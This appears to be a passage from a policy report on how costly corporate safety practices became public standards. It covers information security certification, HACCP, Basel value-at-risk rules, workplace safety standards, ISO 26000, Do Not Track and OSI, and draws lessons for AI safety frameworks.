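In Simcoe's model, each committee member sponsors a proposal. Proposals improve over time, so some delay is worthwhile. Members profit if their own proposal wins, for example because they hold patents on it or have already built it into their products. The winner can offer the losers concessions, such as cheap licences or a technical compromise. If these fully compensated the losers, the committee would agree at the right time. When concessions are costly or inadequate, members hold out too long in the hope that their own proposal will win.

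The IETF was a good place to test this idea because its mix of participants changed quickly. About 50 percent came from private companies in 1993, and over 80 percent did by 2001. Simcoe collected 3,521 drafts that IETF working groups received between 1993 and 2003. For each draft, he measured what share of the organisations on the group's mailing list in the previous year had commercial internet addresses. He called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

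Commercial groups might have been slower because they handled harder technical problems, so Simcoe used a second type of IETF document as a control. These documents describe experiments or give information, and firms have little reason to fight over them because nobody has to comply with them. They go through the same publication process as standards, often in the same working group. If commercial interests were causing conflict, the gap in publication time between the two types should have widened as more companies took part.

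The gap did widen. Simcoe's 2010 manuscript of the article gives these estimates of the extra delay, and the last column shows each estimate multiplied by the 30-point rise in commercial participation.

| Comparison | Extra days per percentage point | Extra days for a 30-point rise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standards against control documents | 7.8 | 234 |
| The same, with the two groups matched on measured characteristics | 6.8 | 204 |
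| The same, within individual working groups | 5.4 | 162 |
| Corrected for drafts that switched type during review | 12.3 | 369 |
| Standards alone, without a control group | 4.2 | 126 |

Simcoe's headline figure is the first, about eight months, which is substantial given that an average standard took 774 days. But much of that effect comes from the control documents, which Simcoe estimates appeared 3.3 days sooner for each extra point of commercial participation. Standards slowed by only about 4.5 days a point (7.8 − 3.3), or four and a half months in all. The eight-month figure is right only if standards would have sped up without conflict, as the control documents did.

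The pattern across subjects supports Simcoe's explanation. Delays grew most in the groups that worked on applications and data transport, where companies were developing new products, and much less for the lower-level protocols that were settled before businesses got involved. Proposals with academic or non-profit authors also took about five months longer than expected from the control group. Simcoe suggests that these authors had less to offer large companies in a bargain, although the effect became statistically uncertain when he compared drafts within the same working group.

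The delay may have led to better standards, and Simcoe couldn't measure how much users lost by waiting, so this evidence doesn't prove that the delay was bad. Farrell and Simcoe, in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, model such disputes as a war of attrition, in which members try to outlast each other. In their model, waiting can help a committee identify the better proposal, but sometimes choosing at random right away would be better. Letting a neutral outsider break the deadlock can work better than either, even if the outsider doesn't know which proposal is better.

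Simcoe studied compatibility standards, which firms follow voluntarily once they have agreed. He points out that in other settings, conflict may instead lead firms to fail to comply, choose a friendlier forum or write competing standards. Quick agreement on a safety practice could therefore be a bad sign, since firms may agree quickly when they don't intend to comply.

### Predictions for the historical cases

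These arguments lead to five predictions about what happened when companies in other industries tried to turn their own practices into public rules.

1. Coordination standards spread without enforcement once firms settle on one. Costly safety practices spread only where regulators, courts, insurers or buyers penalise firms that don't adopt them. A safety practice that most of an industry followed for years at a real cost, without any such pressure or commercial benefit, would count against this.
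2. Agreement takes longer as the commercial stakes rise, especially when the winners can't compensate the losers. The prediction fails if industries standardised contested practices as quickly after large markets had formed as before.
3. Disputes over application leave a rule more precise, and lasting disputes over validity weaken it. A rule that kept its force for decades while major firms openly rejected its purpose would be a counterexample, unless strict enforcement explains it.
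4. Where everyone accepts one forum, those who arrive early and united get most of what they want. Where forums compete, governments and firms with market power decide which one prevails. Late and divided participants should therefore rarely win inside an established body, unless they can take the issue elsewhere.
5. Losers who think the procedure was unfair go on to attack the rule itself. If losers complied just as readily after a vote they considered rigged as after one they considered fair, procedure would matter less than the whaling case suggests.

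## Company practices that became public rules

PDF easily became an ISO standard because most of the market already used it. Practices that reduce risk are a closer match for AI safety, since they cost money and part of the benefit goes to outsiders. In information security, food safety and banking, a company's internal method for reducing risk became a public rule.

### Information security: BS 7799 and ISO/IEC 27001

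*Resistance and power in a security certification scheme* (Silva, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) traces the first public text to 1993, when Britain's Department of Trade and Industry, the British Standards Institution (BSI) and seven large companies wrote a code of practice for protecting information. The companies listed in BSI's *Information Security* (2002) are BOC, BT, Marks and Spencer, Midland Bank, Nationwide, Shell and Unilever. Most used computers rather than sold them, so they stood to gain from better security at their suppliers.

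People in the field usually trace the text to Shell's internal security manual. David Lacey, who managed security for Shell, drafted the original version, according to his TechTarget profile. Silva and colleagues credit the group as a whole, so it is unclear how much of Shell's wording survived.

The British government did not make its suppliers follow the code. When an MP asked in December 1993 whether departments had written it into their contracts, the Home Office cited the government's separate security policy (Hansard, 1993). The trade department, which had sponsored the code, called it a practical guide but used central government standards in its tenders (Hansard, 1993).

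BSI published the code as a British standard, BS 7799, in February 1995. The standard described about 127 controls, which are specific measures such as restricting who can log in to a system. The first edition labelled some of them "key controls". After users and academics objected, the next edition dropped the label and let each organisation choose controls to suit its own risks.

Britain first proposed BS 7799 as an international standard in 1996 and narrowly lost the vote. Some of the countries that had voted for it began using it anyway. Australia and New Zealand replaced the references to British law and published the text as their own standard, and the Netherlands set up a certification scheme. Britain proposed it again in October 1999, under the fast-track procedure, and won the vote. After eight minor changes, the code became ISO/IEC 17799 in December 2000.

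In ESJ's *Evaluating the New ISO 17799 Standard* (2005), Michael Rasmussen, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said that every G-7 country except Britain had voted against the standard and that it had passed with support from smaller countries. If six countries did vote no, at least 18 others must have voted yes to keep the negative votes to a quarter of the total. Rasmussen said the objections concerned the standard's wording, its focus on large centralised organisations, its thin guidance on risk analysis and its conflicts with some countries' laws, including privacy laws. Other critics complained about the fast track, which, according to SC Media's *ISO 17799*, left little opportunity to resolve conflicts with existing standards.

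These disputes were mostly over what the code should contain, and the losing side worked to change it. NIST's *International Standard ISO/IEC 17799:2000 Code of Practice for Information Security Management* (2002) describes the United States as strongly in favour of a major revision, which was already under way. NIST considered the text too general to support either an in-depth security review or a certification programme. The revised edition of 2005 covered outside suppliers, security incidents and risk assessment in more detail.

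Another limitation of the code was that auditors couldn't fail a firm for ignoring it, because it only advised organisations on what they "should" do. Alicia Clay of NIST said in CIO's *Standards für IT-Sicherheit* that firms claiming to comply with ISO 17799 did not really comply unless they turned every "should" into "shall".

BSI had already dealt with this problem in Britain. In February 1998 it published a second part of BS 7799, which used "shall" and set requirements for an information security management system. An organisation must assess its risks, choose controls, explain any it leaves out, and keep reviewing the result. An auditor can check all of this without deciding how secure the organisation ought to be. ISO and the IEC did not adopt the second part until October 2005, as ISO/IEC 27001.

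The British government also backed a stricter certification scheme, c:cure, which failed. Ordinary certification requires an accreditation body to approve the company that carries out audits, and c:cure also required each auditor to pass a personal assessment. The DTI put £1 million into the scheme and hoped for 20 to 30 certificates in the first year. According to Silva and colleagues, c:cure had produced ten by July 2000, more than two years after its launch, and it closed that October.

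One reason was that the auditor assessments were expensive, and certification companies passed the expense on. The scheme also had a cheaper competitor, because BSI managed c:cure while selling ordinary certification against the same standard. Silva and colleagues conclude that the sponsors had relied on the market and had no way to make anyone choose the more rigorous option. This is the outcome we would expect from the payoff table for safety standards when there is no penalty for declining.

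Ordinary certification grew slowly as well. In a 1998 survey of 1,000 British organisations, only 25 percent had heard of BS 7799 and 5 percent planned to seek certification. For *Information Security Standards*, Ezingeard and Birchall studied 18 certified British companies, about a fifth of the total at the time, which implies that only about 90 were certified. They note that take-up was lower than that of other standards, such as the ISO 9000 quality management series, would have suggested. Customers could press for compliance without asking for a certificate. A bank's security chief told Silva and colleagues that his company's contracts required partners to meet BS 7799 or an equivalent and gave it the right to audit them. Tens of thousands of organisations now hold ISO/IEC 27001 certificates, many of them because a customer asked for one.

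### Food safety: HACCP

Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points, or HACCP, is a method for preventing contamination during production instead of looking for it afterwards. It came out of the American space programme. The food company Pillsbury became a contractor for the programme in 1959, according to Food Safety Magazine, and at first worked on bite-sized food that wouldn't crumble in zero gravity. HACCP took shape over the following decade, though some chronologies date it to 1959.

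Its main developers were Howard Bauman, a Pillsbury microbiologist, and Paul Lachance of NASA, who worked with the US Army's laboratories at Natick, Massachusetts, according to NASA's *How the Moon Landing Led to Safer Food for Everyone*. Lachance set strict limits on bacteria in the astronauts' food. The usual way to meet such limits was to test finished products, but this works poorly when contamination is rare. If 1 percent of packages are contaminated, testing 60 packages will miss the problem 55 percent of the time (0.99⁶⁰ = 0.55), and a 95 percent chance of detecting it requires testing 299. Testing also destroys the packages.

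The developers therefore looked for the points in production where a hazard could enter, set up a control for each one, monitored it and documented everything. The method had three principles when Pillsbury presented it to the food industry in 1971, according to *Historical View* (2006), a chronology on a food safety blog. It now has seven, which the Government of Newfoundland and Labrador sets out in its guidance to food businesses. A dairy might apply them like this:

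1. Analyse the hazards. Raw milk can carry dangerous bacteria.
2. Identify the critical control points, where a control can prevent or remove a hazard. Here that is the pasteuriser.
3. Set a critical limit, such as at least 72°C for 15 seconds.
4. Monitor the limit by recording the temperature continuously.
5. Decide in advance what to do after a failure, for example sending underheated milk back through the pasteuriser.
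6. Verify that the system works by calibrating thermometers and testing samples.
7. Keep records of all of this.

Regulation based on hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP) began with canned food. Fatal botulism poisoning in 1971 led the National Canners Association to seek stricter standards, according to barfblog's *NASA Apollo program helped boost US food safety*. The canners had a commercial reason to want them, because a poisoning from one firm's product can frighten customers away from the whole industry. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued rules for low-acid canned food in 1973, based partly on HACCP, according to Food Quality & Safety. Bauman (1995), in *The origin and concept of HACCP*, cites a report on the method that Pillsbury wrote under an FDA contract at the time.

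Rules for other foods took much longer. In 1980 the FDA, the Department of Agriculture and two other federal bodies asked the National Research Council for advice on microbiological standards. Its 1985 report recommended putting HACCP into food regulation. An advisory committee published the seven principles in 1989 and revised them in 1992, adding preparatory steps and the basic hygiene measures a plant needs before HACCP can work.

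The international text came from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a body of governments that the UN's food and health agencies run jointly. In the late 1960s it adopted general principles of food hygiene, which FAO, the UN's food agency, describes as the basis of its hygiene standards for the next 50 years. In 1993 it issued guidelines on HACCP, which later became part of those principles. Before 1993, there was a dispute over whether to limit bacteria in finished foods. The World Health Organization called such limits "not scientifically correct", according to the archival study *The Emergence of International Safety Standards and Guidelines*. HACCP gave regulators something else to check, though many countries also kept some limits on finished foods.

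Codex texts are voluntary, but under a World Trade Organization agreement on food safety, national rules that conform to them have been presumed lawful since 1995. That gave governments a reason to write HACCP into their own laws, though some were already doing so.

A 1993 European Community directive required food businesses to use HACCP principles, and Regulation 852/2004 extended and tightened the duty. Food businesses other than farms and other primary producers must now maintain permanent procedures based on those principles. The United States introduced its requirements one food at a time. The FDA issued a HACCP rule for seafood in 1995. The Department of Agriculture required HACCP for meat and poultry in 1996, after contaminated hamburgers killed four children in 1993. The FDA later added juice, and a 2011 law required most other food plants to carry out a similar hazard analysis.

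The main objections in the United States concerned who would inspect the meat. Federal inspectors traditionally examined carcasses themselves, but a pilot project based on HACCP had plant employees do this while federal inspectors watched. The inspectors' union sued, and in 2000 a federal appeals court ruled that the law required government inspectors to inspect the carcasses. The Department of Agriculture then changed the project to put inspectors back on the slaughter line.

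A second case, brought by a Texas company called Supreme Beef, limited what the government could do when a plant's meat failed salmonella tests. The department had tried to withdraw its inspectors from the company's plant, which would have closed it, because too many samples of its ground beef contained salmonella. In 2001 another appeals court held that the department lacked the power to do this. The bacteria might have arrived in the raw meat, so the test didn't show that the plant itself was unsanitary. Inspectors could still enforce the HACCP plan, but a plant could follow its plan and still produce contaminated meat, which the government had less power to prevent.

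### Bank risk: value-at-risk

In the late 1980s the bank J.P. Morgan developed a way to summarise its trading risk in a single figure. By the usual account, its chairman, Dennis Weatherstone, wanted a one-page report at 4.15 every afternoon showing how much the bank might lose over the next day.

The figure, called value-at-risk (VaR), is the amount that a portfolio's losses over a given period should exceed only with a given small probability. If a bank's one-day 99% VaR is $10 million, the bank should expect to lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in 100.

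In October 1994 J.P. Morgan published its method under the name RiskMetrics, along with free daily data on how much prices moved and how closely they moved together. The method estimates tomorrow's variance, the square of the volatility, from today's estimate and today's price change:

new variance = 0.94 × old variance + 0.06 × (latest price change)²

If volatility is 1 percent a day and the market then falls 4 percent, the new variance is 0.94 × 1 + 0.06 × 16 = 1.90. Its square root gives a new volatility of about 1.38 percent, more than a third higher than before.

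The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets the main international standards for bank regulation, which become binding only when members put them into national law. In 1993 it proposed fixed capital charges for trading risk. Capital is the money a bank's owners stand to lose before its creditors do. Large banks objected that fixed charges took too little account of how gains in one position offset losses in another, and they wanted to use their own models. After a trial in 1994, the Committee drafted a new proposal that started from the approach "common to many large banks using proprietary models", and amended its capital accord accordingly in January 1996.

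The Committee let each bank use its own model, subject to a supervisor's approval and some common settings, rather than adopting RiskMetrics itself. RiskMetrics normally measured losses over one day at 95 percent confidence, but the Committee chose ten days and 99 percent. It also required the data in a model to have an average age of at least six months, whereas the average is only about 17 trading days in the RiskMetrics formula with its standard weight of 0.94.

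A bank had to hold capital equal to its latest value at risk (VaR) or its average VaR over the previous 60 trading days times a multiplier of at least 3, whichever was higher. Suppose a bank's daily results follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1 million. Its one-day 99% VaR is $2.33 million. Multiplying by the square root of ten gives a ten-day VaR of about $7.4 million, so with a multiplier of 3 the bank needs about $22 million in capital. Banks complained that a multiplier of 3 was too high, but many still expected to need less capital with their own models than under the fixed charges.

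That gave banks an incentive to underestimate risk. The Committee responded in *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) by having each model's predictions compared with what happened. Each day, the bank compares its one-day 99% VaR with that day's trading result. A loss larger than the VaR counts as an exception. The test uses one day because a bank's portfolio can change a great deal in ten days. Every quarter, the bank counts the exceptions over the past 250 trading days.

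An accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average. If each day is independent, the number follows a binomial distribution, so an accurate model has an 8.1 percent chance of producing none (0.99²⁵⁰). The Committee divided the results into three zones and set a higher multiplier for more exceptions.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Capital in the example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
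| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | $22.1 million |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | $25.0 million |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | $25.7 million |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | $26.8 million |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | $27.6 million |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | $28.3 million |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | $29.4 million |

The increases are meant to bring a weak model back up to standard. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the VaR covers only 98 percent of days. If results are normally distributed, the 99th percentile is about 1.14 times the 98th, so the multiplier rises from 3 to roughly 3.4 (3 × 1.14).

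In the yellow zone, the higher multiplier applies unless the bank can show that its model is sound. In the red zone, the increase is almost automatic, although the Committee allowed for rare cases in which a sudden market change causes a run of exceptions. Supervisors can also forbid a bank to use a seriously flawed model.

The Committee used zones because no single cut-off could separate good models from bad ones. It calculated how often models of different quality would land in each zone.

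| Share of days the VaR really covers | Green | Yellow | Red |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | Under 0.1% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model that fails at twice the intended rate still has a 44 percent chance of incurring no penalty in a given year. The Committee knew this but considered an imperfect test better than leaving everything to the supervisor's discretion.

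### Why regulators replaced value-at-risk

In the 2008 financial crisis, most banks' trading losses far exceeded the capital that the rules had required. Backtesting couldn't fix the problem. Many models relied on data from calm years, and the ten-day period made sense only if banks could sell or hedge their positions quickly, which they often couldn't do in the crisis.

VaR also doesn't measure how large the worst losses could be. Suppose a bank holds a bond that has a 0.8% chance of defaulting, which would cost the bank $100 million. Because the chance of any loss is below 1%, the bond's 99% VaR is zero, and it would still be zero if the loss were $1 billion. A bank could therefore reduce its capital requirement by taking on rare but enormous risks.

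VaR can even make diversification look riskier. If the bank splits its money between two such bonds that default independently, it loses $50 million on each default. The chance of at least one default is 1.6 percent (1 − 0.992²), so VaR rises from zero to $50 million, although the bank is much less likely to lose the full $100 million. Mathematicians pointed out this flaw in the late 1990s, well before the crisis.

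In 2009 the Basel Committee added a second VaR charge, calculated from a period of severe market stress. In 2016 it decided to replace VaR with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5 percent of cases. For the single bond, those cases include the 0.8 percent chance of losing $100 million, so expected shortfall is 0.8/2.5 × $100 million = $32 million. It is also $32 million for the two smaller bonds, so splitting the money no longer increases the measured risk.

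For normally distributed results, replacing the 99% VaR with expected shortfall makes almost no difference, because the two measures are 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations. The gap is larger for portfolios with a greater risk of extreme losses. The new rules also calibrate expected shortfall to a period of stress and use longer holding periods for assets that are hard to sell.

Regulators kept the backtesting requirement, partly because expected shortfall is harder to check against daily results. The Basel Committee's current *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* also applies it to individual trading desks. Countries have been slow to put expected shortfall into national law, and the European Union has postponed it more than once.

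Officials wrote the 1996 rule, many countries gave it legal force, and it included a statistical test, but the measure it relied on was still unsound. Official approval also gave banks a reason to keep using that measure after its flaws were known.

### What the three practices had in common

Each practice ended up meeting some of the four tests for a stable public norm better than others.

| Test | ISO/IEC 27001 | HACCP | Value-at-risk rule |
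| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public authorship | Met: national bodies approve the text | Met: governments and legislators decide | Met for the rule, though each bank builds its own model |
| General reach | Partly: voluntary, but many customers demand it | Met: required by law for most food businesses in the EU and many in the US | Partly: binds banks that choose to use their own models |
| Durability | Met: ISO and the IEC have revised it but kept its structure | Met: in American law since the 1970s | Partly: the backtest lasted, but the Committee replaced the measure |
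| Outside checking | Partly: auditors check, but the firm pays them | Met: government inspectors can examine plans and records | Met by supervisors, although the public sees much less |

HACCP, a food safety system, is the strongest example, largely because governments made it compulsory and already employed inspectors. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is weaker evidence because the firm decides which parts of its business the certificate covers, and outsiders rarely see the auditor's report.

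All three practices gave outsiders something definite to examine: a documented choice of controls, a temperature record or a count of exceptions. The public rules also left many decisions to the firm. ISO/IEC 27001 doesn't fix a level of security, HACCP lets a plant identify its own control points, and the Basel rule accepted different models. This made agreement easier, since firms with different risks could follow the same rule, but a firm can comply and still be unsafe. AI safety frameworks are similar in that each developer chooses its own thresholds and tests.

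Somebody also had to demand these costly safety practices, which did not spread on their merits alone. NASA required safe food from Pillsbury, and regulators acted after people died. Companies wrote BS 7799 into contracts with their partners. Banks, unusually, asked to be regulated by their own method, because many expected the alternative, a fixed charge, to cost them more.

The two practices that took longer to become public standards held up better than value-at-risk. The British security code took 12 years to become an auditable international standard, and HACCP took about three decades to reach the Codex. Value-at-risk entered the Basel rule 15 months after J.P. Morgan published it, although banks had used such models for several years before that. Three cases are too few to show that speed caused the problem, especially since a longer wait in calm markets might not have revealed the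 flaw. All three practices also became public rules, and those that didn't may have had the same features.

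## Practices that were blocked, diluted or displaced

Some practices reached a standards body but came out late, weakened or not at all. Workplace safety management took 22 years to go from a British guide to an ISO standard. ISO covered social responsibility only as guidance. A privacy signal for web browsers never had an agreed rule for how websites should respond to it. An official set of computer network standards was approved, but few people used it.

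### Delay: workplace safety management

An occupational health and safety management system is a company's routine for finding hazards at work, controlling them and checking the results. Like ISO/IEC 27001, it prescribes a process and leaves the level of safety to the firm and the law. In 1996 BSI published a guide to such systems, BS 8800, and ISO held a workshop in Geneva on whether to write an international standard.

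Most of the thirteen national standards bodies that gave their views at the workshop opposed ISO continuing the work, according to Newsletter du BTS (1996). Only those of Australia, Denmark, Ireland and Spain supported it. The workshop concluded that the International Labour Organization (ILO) would be better placed to do the work, according to the minutes of a later meeting (ILO, 2001). The ILO is a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions write labour standards together.

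Unions objected to ISO writing the standard, not to safety management itself. In a union statement, *ISO Health And Safety Grab Voted Down*, IndustriALL complains that workers have an equal voice at the ILO but none at ISO, where companies have strong influence. Because the disagreement was about who should have authority over the standard, better evidence or a cheaper standard would not have settled it.

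BSI tried again in 2000 with a milder proposal, for a standard that could not be used for certification. IndustriALL (2000) reports that BSI argued ISO could respond to the market faster alone than in partnership with the ILO, and that the proposal failed by three votes after unions lobbied governments and national standards bodies.

By then the supporters of a certifiable standard had already found another way to get one. In 1999 a private consortium, with BSI's commercial arm as its secretariat, published OHSAS 18001. Eastern Research Group's *Occupational Health and Safety Management Systems* (2023), a study for the U.S. Department of Labor, lists the 13 organisations that took part. Nine were certification bodies, which stood to earn money from auditing against the standard, and none was a trade union. Little public information exists about how the consortium wrote it.

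The ILO published its own guidelines in 2001, but they had no outside certification, so a firm could only declare that it followed them. Companies that wanted a certificate to show customers used OHSAS 18001. The consortium's surveys counted 3,898 certificates in 2003 and 92,302 in 2011, although the figures for some years include certificates for similar national standards.

In 2007 the ILO's governing body asked ISO to stay out of occupational health and safety management. BSI proposed a standard again in 2013, which Eastern Research Group counts as the fourth attempt. BSI pointed out in the ballot papers (ISO, *New work item proposal*, 2013) that organisations in 127 countries were using OHSAS 18001 or something like it, including countries that had opposed an ISO standard. ISO's secretary-general told members that only they could decide whether to take up a new field, whatever the ILO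 thought, and this time they approved the proposal.

The ISO 45001 project was planned for three years and took almost five. Committee members sent about 2,500 comments on the first committee draft and did not approve it. In May 2016 the enquiry vote failed too. According to EUROGIP's *Negative vote on the ISO 45001 draft standard* (2016), 71 percent of the committee's 56 participating members supported the draft, more than the two-thirds it needed, but 28 percent of all votes were against, which was too many to pass. The opponents included France, Germany, Italy, Canada and the United States. The 28 percent figure is consistent with 16 votes against out of 58, so the draft would have passed if two opponents had changed sides.

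The ILO had agreed in 2013 to work with ISO, on condition that the standard did not conflict with international labour standards and that the ILO had an effective part in writing it. The union federation PSI (2016) believed that ISO had broken those terms, and it campaigned for a no vote. In June 2016, 114 experts met in Canada to work through about 3,000 comments. EUROGIP's *What consequences of the negative vote on the ISO 45001 draft standard?* reports that they spent a long time on the definition of "worker", which affects whom an employer must protect and consult. Gasnier's *L'OIT face au développement de normes volontaires* (2019), a study based on archives and interviews, also treats workers' participation as central to the dispute between the two organisations.

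A second draft of ISO 45001 won 88 percent approval in 2017, with Spain, Germany and France still against, according to the law firm CMS. ASSP's *New global standard considered a milestone in creating safer workplaces* (2018) reports that the final vote was 93 percent in favour, and ISO published the standard in March 2018. The objectors had won a partial concession, an extra section on worker participation that is not in the template ISO uses for all its management standards.

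Many of them remained unhappy. The TUC, Britain's union federation, still thought that governments, employers and unions should write such rules at the ILO, without groups that sell consulting and certification. On the employers' side, *Three important ISO developments* (2017), published by the International Organisation of Employers, called the second draft "problematic" and urged members to press for changes that companies could accept.

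The dispute over authority delayed the formal standard by two decades but didn't stop the practice from spreading. Unions kept the subject out of ISO, where they could at least lobby national bodies, and a consortium that gave them no seat took it up instead. It is unclear whether any of this made workplaces safer, because Eastern Research Group found little scientific evidence on how well these standards work.

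### Dilution: social responsibility

ISO began considering a standard on social responsibility in 2002. The term covers how an organisation treats its workers, customers, neighbours and the environment, and whether it respects human rights. ISO conceded that parts of the subject were "qualitatively different" from its usual work, according to Duurzaam Ondernemen's *ISO to go ahead with guidelines for social responsibility*.

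After a conference in Stockholm in June 2004, ISO's senior managers decided to develop a guidance document that was not intended for certification (ISO 2004). This was the most important concession, and it came before drafting began. The working group first met in Brazil in March 2005, when ISO expected to publish the document in 2008 (ISO 2005).

Countries disagreed mainly about values, but also about trade. India feared that richer countries would use the standard's labour conditions to keep out goods from suppliers that could not meet them. China saw the references to human rights conventions as a threat to its sovereignty and lobbied other countries to vote no, according to IHRB's *ISO 26000 new standard for human rights*.

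In the February 2010 enquiry vote, 60 countries supported the draft and 18, or 23 percent, opposed it. If two supporters had switched to no, the opposition would have exceeded the 25 percent limit. The opponents included China, India, Russia, Vietnam, Malaysia and Turkey, as Reuters Events' *After nearly a decade of wrangling* reports, while the United States voted yes after earlier lobbying against the draft.

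ISO published the standard that November as ISO 26000, after a final vote with 94 percent in favour. ANSI's *It's crystal clear. No certification to ISO 26000 guidance standard* (2010) explains that auditors have nothing to certify, because the text contains no requirements. The standard also rules out regulatory and contractual use. One clause states that ISO 26000 is not meant to be an international standard under World Trade Organization rules. This clause directly addresses India's fear, since those rules help governments defend regulations that follow an international standard.

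The British information security standard BS 7799 began as advice, and the British Standards Institution later added a second part with requirements. In 2017 Sweden's standards body proposed a permanent ISO committee on social responsibility, which could likewise have moved from advice to requirements. The International Organisation of Employers called this a "terrible proposal" and asked its members to lobby against it, partly because the committee might write certifiable standards. According to *ISO 26000 review unlikely*, a page by the certification company TQCSI, the International Labour Organization and the main international union and business federations also opposed it.

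Unions were far less hostile to ISO 26000 than to ISO 45001. PSI attributes this to how ISO worked with the ILO, which was satisfied with the result for ISO 26000. The lack of certification probably helped too, because nobody could use ISO 26000 to displace ILO rules or to sell an employer a certificate of good conduct.

By 2013 at least 60 countries had adopted ISO 26000 as a national standard, according to ISO (2013). That figure reveals little about how companies behave, because a national body can adopt guidance with almost no effort. ISO 26000 meets the test of public authorship and has proved durable, but it fails the test of outside checking because outsiders have no agreed way to tell whether a firm follows it.

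### Failure: Do Not Track

When a browser loads a web page, it sends a short text message, called an HTTP request, to the computer that holds the page. It usually sends more requests to other companies' computers for advertisements, images and hidden measuring code. Do Not Track added the line "DNT: 1" to each of these requests if the user preferred not to be tracked. "DNT: 0" meant the user agreed to tracking, and a browser whose user had made no choice was supposed to leave the line out.

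A company that received the signal could stop collecting data, collect less or carry on as before, because the signal itself did not block anything. Adding the line took browser makers very little work, and Mozilla, Microsoft and Apple all did so in the first half of 2011. In September that year the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for the web, set up a group to agree on what the signal meant and what its recipients should do.

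The members could not agree on what counted as tracking. For example, an advertising company with code on both a news site and a furniture shop's site could record that someone read about back pain on the first and later visited the second. Many privacy advocates wanted the signal to stop the company from collecting this data. Advertisers were more willing to stop using the data to choose advertisements, but wanted to keep collecting it for purposes such as market research.

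*Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019), the group's final document, defines tracking as collecting data on a person's activity in several separate "contexts" and keeping, using or sharing what is learned outside the context it came from. Sites controlled by one company, or jointly by several, can form a single context. Under this definition, the advertising company in the example would be tracking, but the news site would not be if it only recorded what its own readers read. Nor would a large company that combined data from its own search engine, email service and video site, as long as users could easily see that one company owned all three. The wording of a technical definition could therefore shift a good deal of business from small advertising networks to large internet companies.

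Another dispute was over who had to make the choice. In 2012 Microsoft announced that its next browser would send the signal unless users turned it off. Advertisers said they would not honour it, since it no longer showed what a user wanted. Honouring the signal would have cost them little if only a few privacy-minded people switched it on, but could have cost a great deal if every copy of a major browser sent it by default. The final document contains the advertisers' position on this point, and Microsoft dropped its default in 2015.

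The Digital Advertising Alliance, the main American trade body in the talks, walked out in September 2013. Consumer Watchdog's *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort* reported that the co-chair Peter Swire had left the same month and doubted that the group would succeed. Consumer Watchdog also reported that, in a poll of those who remained, privacy advocates and advertisers both wanted to end the talks, while Microsoft wanted to continue. Twitter and Pinterest honoured the signal voluntarily, but *The End of Do Not Track* notes that each decided for itself what to stop doing.

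The group did finish a specification for the signal, and by June 2018 all the major browsers could send it, according to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018). But the specification, by Fielding and Singer, does not define what a recipient must do to comply. That was left to a companion document, *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019), which describes practices that a site "may claim" to follow. A site that made no such claim broke no rule, and the W3C had no power to punish sites in any case.

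In January 2019 the W3C closed its Do Not Track group because too few companies had adopted the group's work. Apple removed the Do Not Track signal from its Safari browser the next month. The University of Oxford's *Do Not Track* (2020) explains that by then the signal could make users easier to track, because an unusual browser setting helps companies recognise a user without cookies.

Do Not Track combined two standards. The format of the signal was a coordination standard, and browser makers adopted it within months. The duty to respect the signal was an externality standard, under which companies would give up advertising income to protect other people's privacy. The disagreement was mostly about cost, though there was a real difference over values behind it. The group could not compensate advertisers or compel them to comply.

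A later signal, the Global Privacy Control, works in almost the same way as Do Not Track, but California law requires many businesses to treat it as a request not to sell the user's data. In 2022 the retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case that the state's attorney general had brought partly because it ignored the signal. The attorney general's regulations had also defined what such a signal meant, which the W3C group working on Do Not Track had failed to do in seven years.

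### Displacement: OSI and TCP/IP

In the 1970s, computers from different manufacturers could rarely exchange data. ISO began work in 1977 on a common set of rules called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). In 1984 it published the overall plan for OSI, which divides communication into seven layers. Governments and large companies expected OSI to become the world's network standard.

The internet runs on a rival set of rules, TCP/IP. Vint Cerf and Bob Kahn published the basic design in 1974, and the U.S. Defense Department paid for its development. The department's research network, the ARPANET, switched to TCP/IP on 1 January 1983, before ISO had published its seven-layer plan. The University of California, Berkeley, also used defence money to include TCP/IP in its version of the Unix operating system, which spread quickly among universities. The National Science Foundation then chose TCP/IP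 for the network it built to connect universities.

The OSI committees had to satisfy groups that wanted different designs. Telephone companies favoured networks that set up and managed a connection for each exchange, as in a phone call. Many computer engineers preferred to send each packet separately and let the computers at either end deal with any losses. Each design suited the equipment and skills its supporters already had, so the dispute was largely about who would have to change. ISO included both. Its transport standard, which covers the delivery of data from one end of a network to the other, came in five classes, and two products could both comply with it yet be unable to work together.

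TCP/IP's designers also disagreed, but they could test their ideas on a working network. In 1992 David Clark, one of the internet's architects, summed up the engineers' method as "rough consensus and running code". Proposals that worked gained users, and each new user gave others more reason to adopt them.

American purchasing rules couldn't stop TCP/IP from displacing the OSI networking standards. From August 1990, federal agencies had to ask for OSI when they bought new networks. Many bought products that could run OSI but kept using TCP/IP, and the government dropped the requirement in 1995. Some parts of OSI survived, including X.509, the certificate format web browsers still use to check a site's identity.

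For coordination standards such as TCP/IP, developers may do well to skip the committees and let the best working practice win, because each new adopter makes the standard more useful to the next. Safety practices usually lack this effect. As with the two factories on the lake, a firm's benefit from adopting a practice does not grow with the number of firms already following it.

Competition may select the wrong safety practice. Users of competing network designs soon find out which one delivers their data, but firms choosing between safety practices have a reason to pick the cheaper one, and the people it fails to protect are often not their customers. The demanding British certification scheme c:cure lost to ordinary certification in this way. A test for a rare disaster can also look successful for years simply because no disaster has happened.

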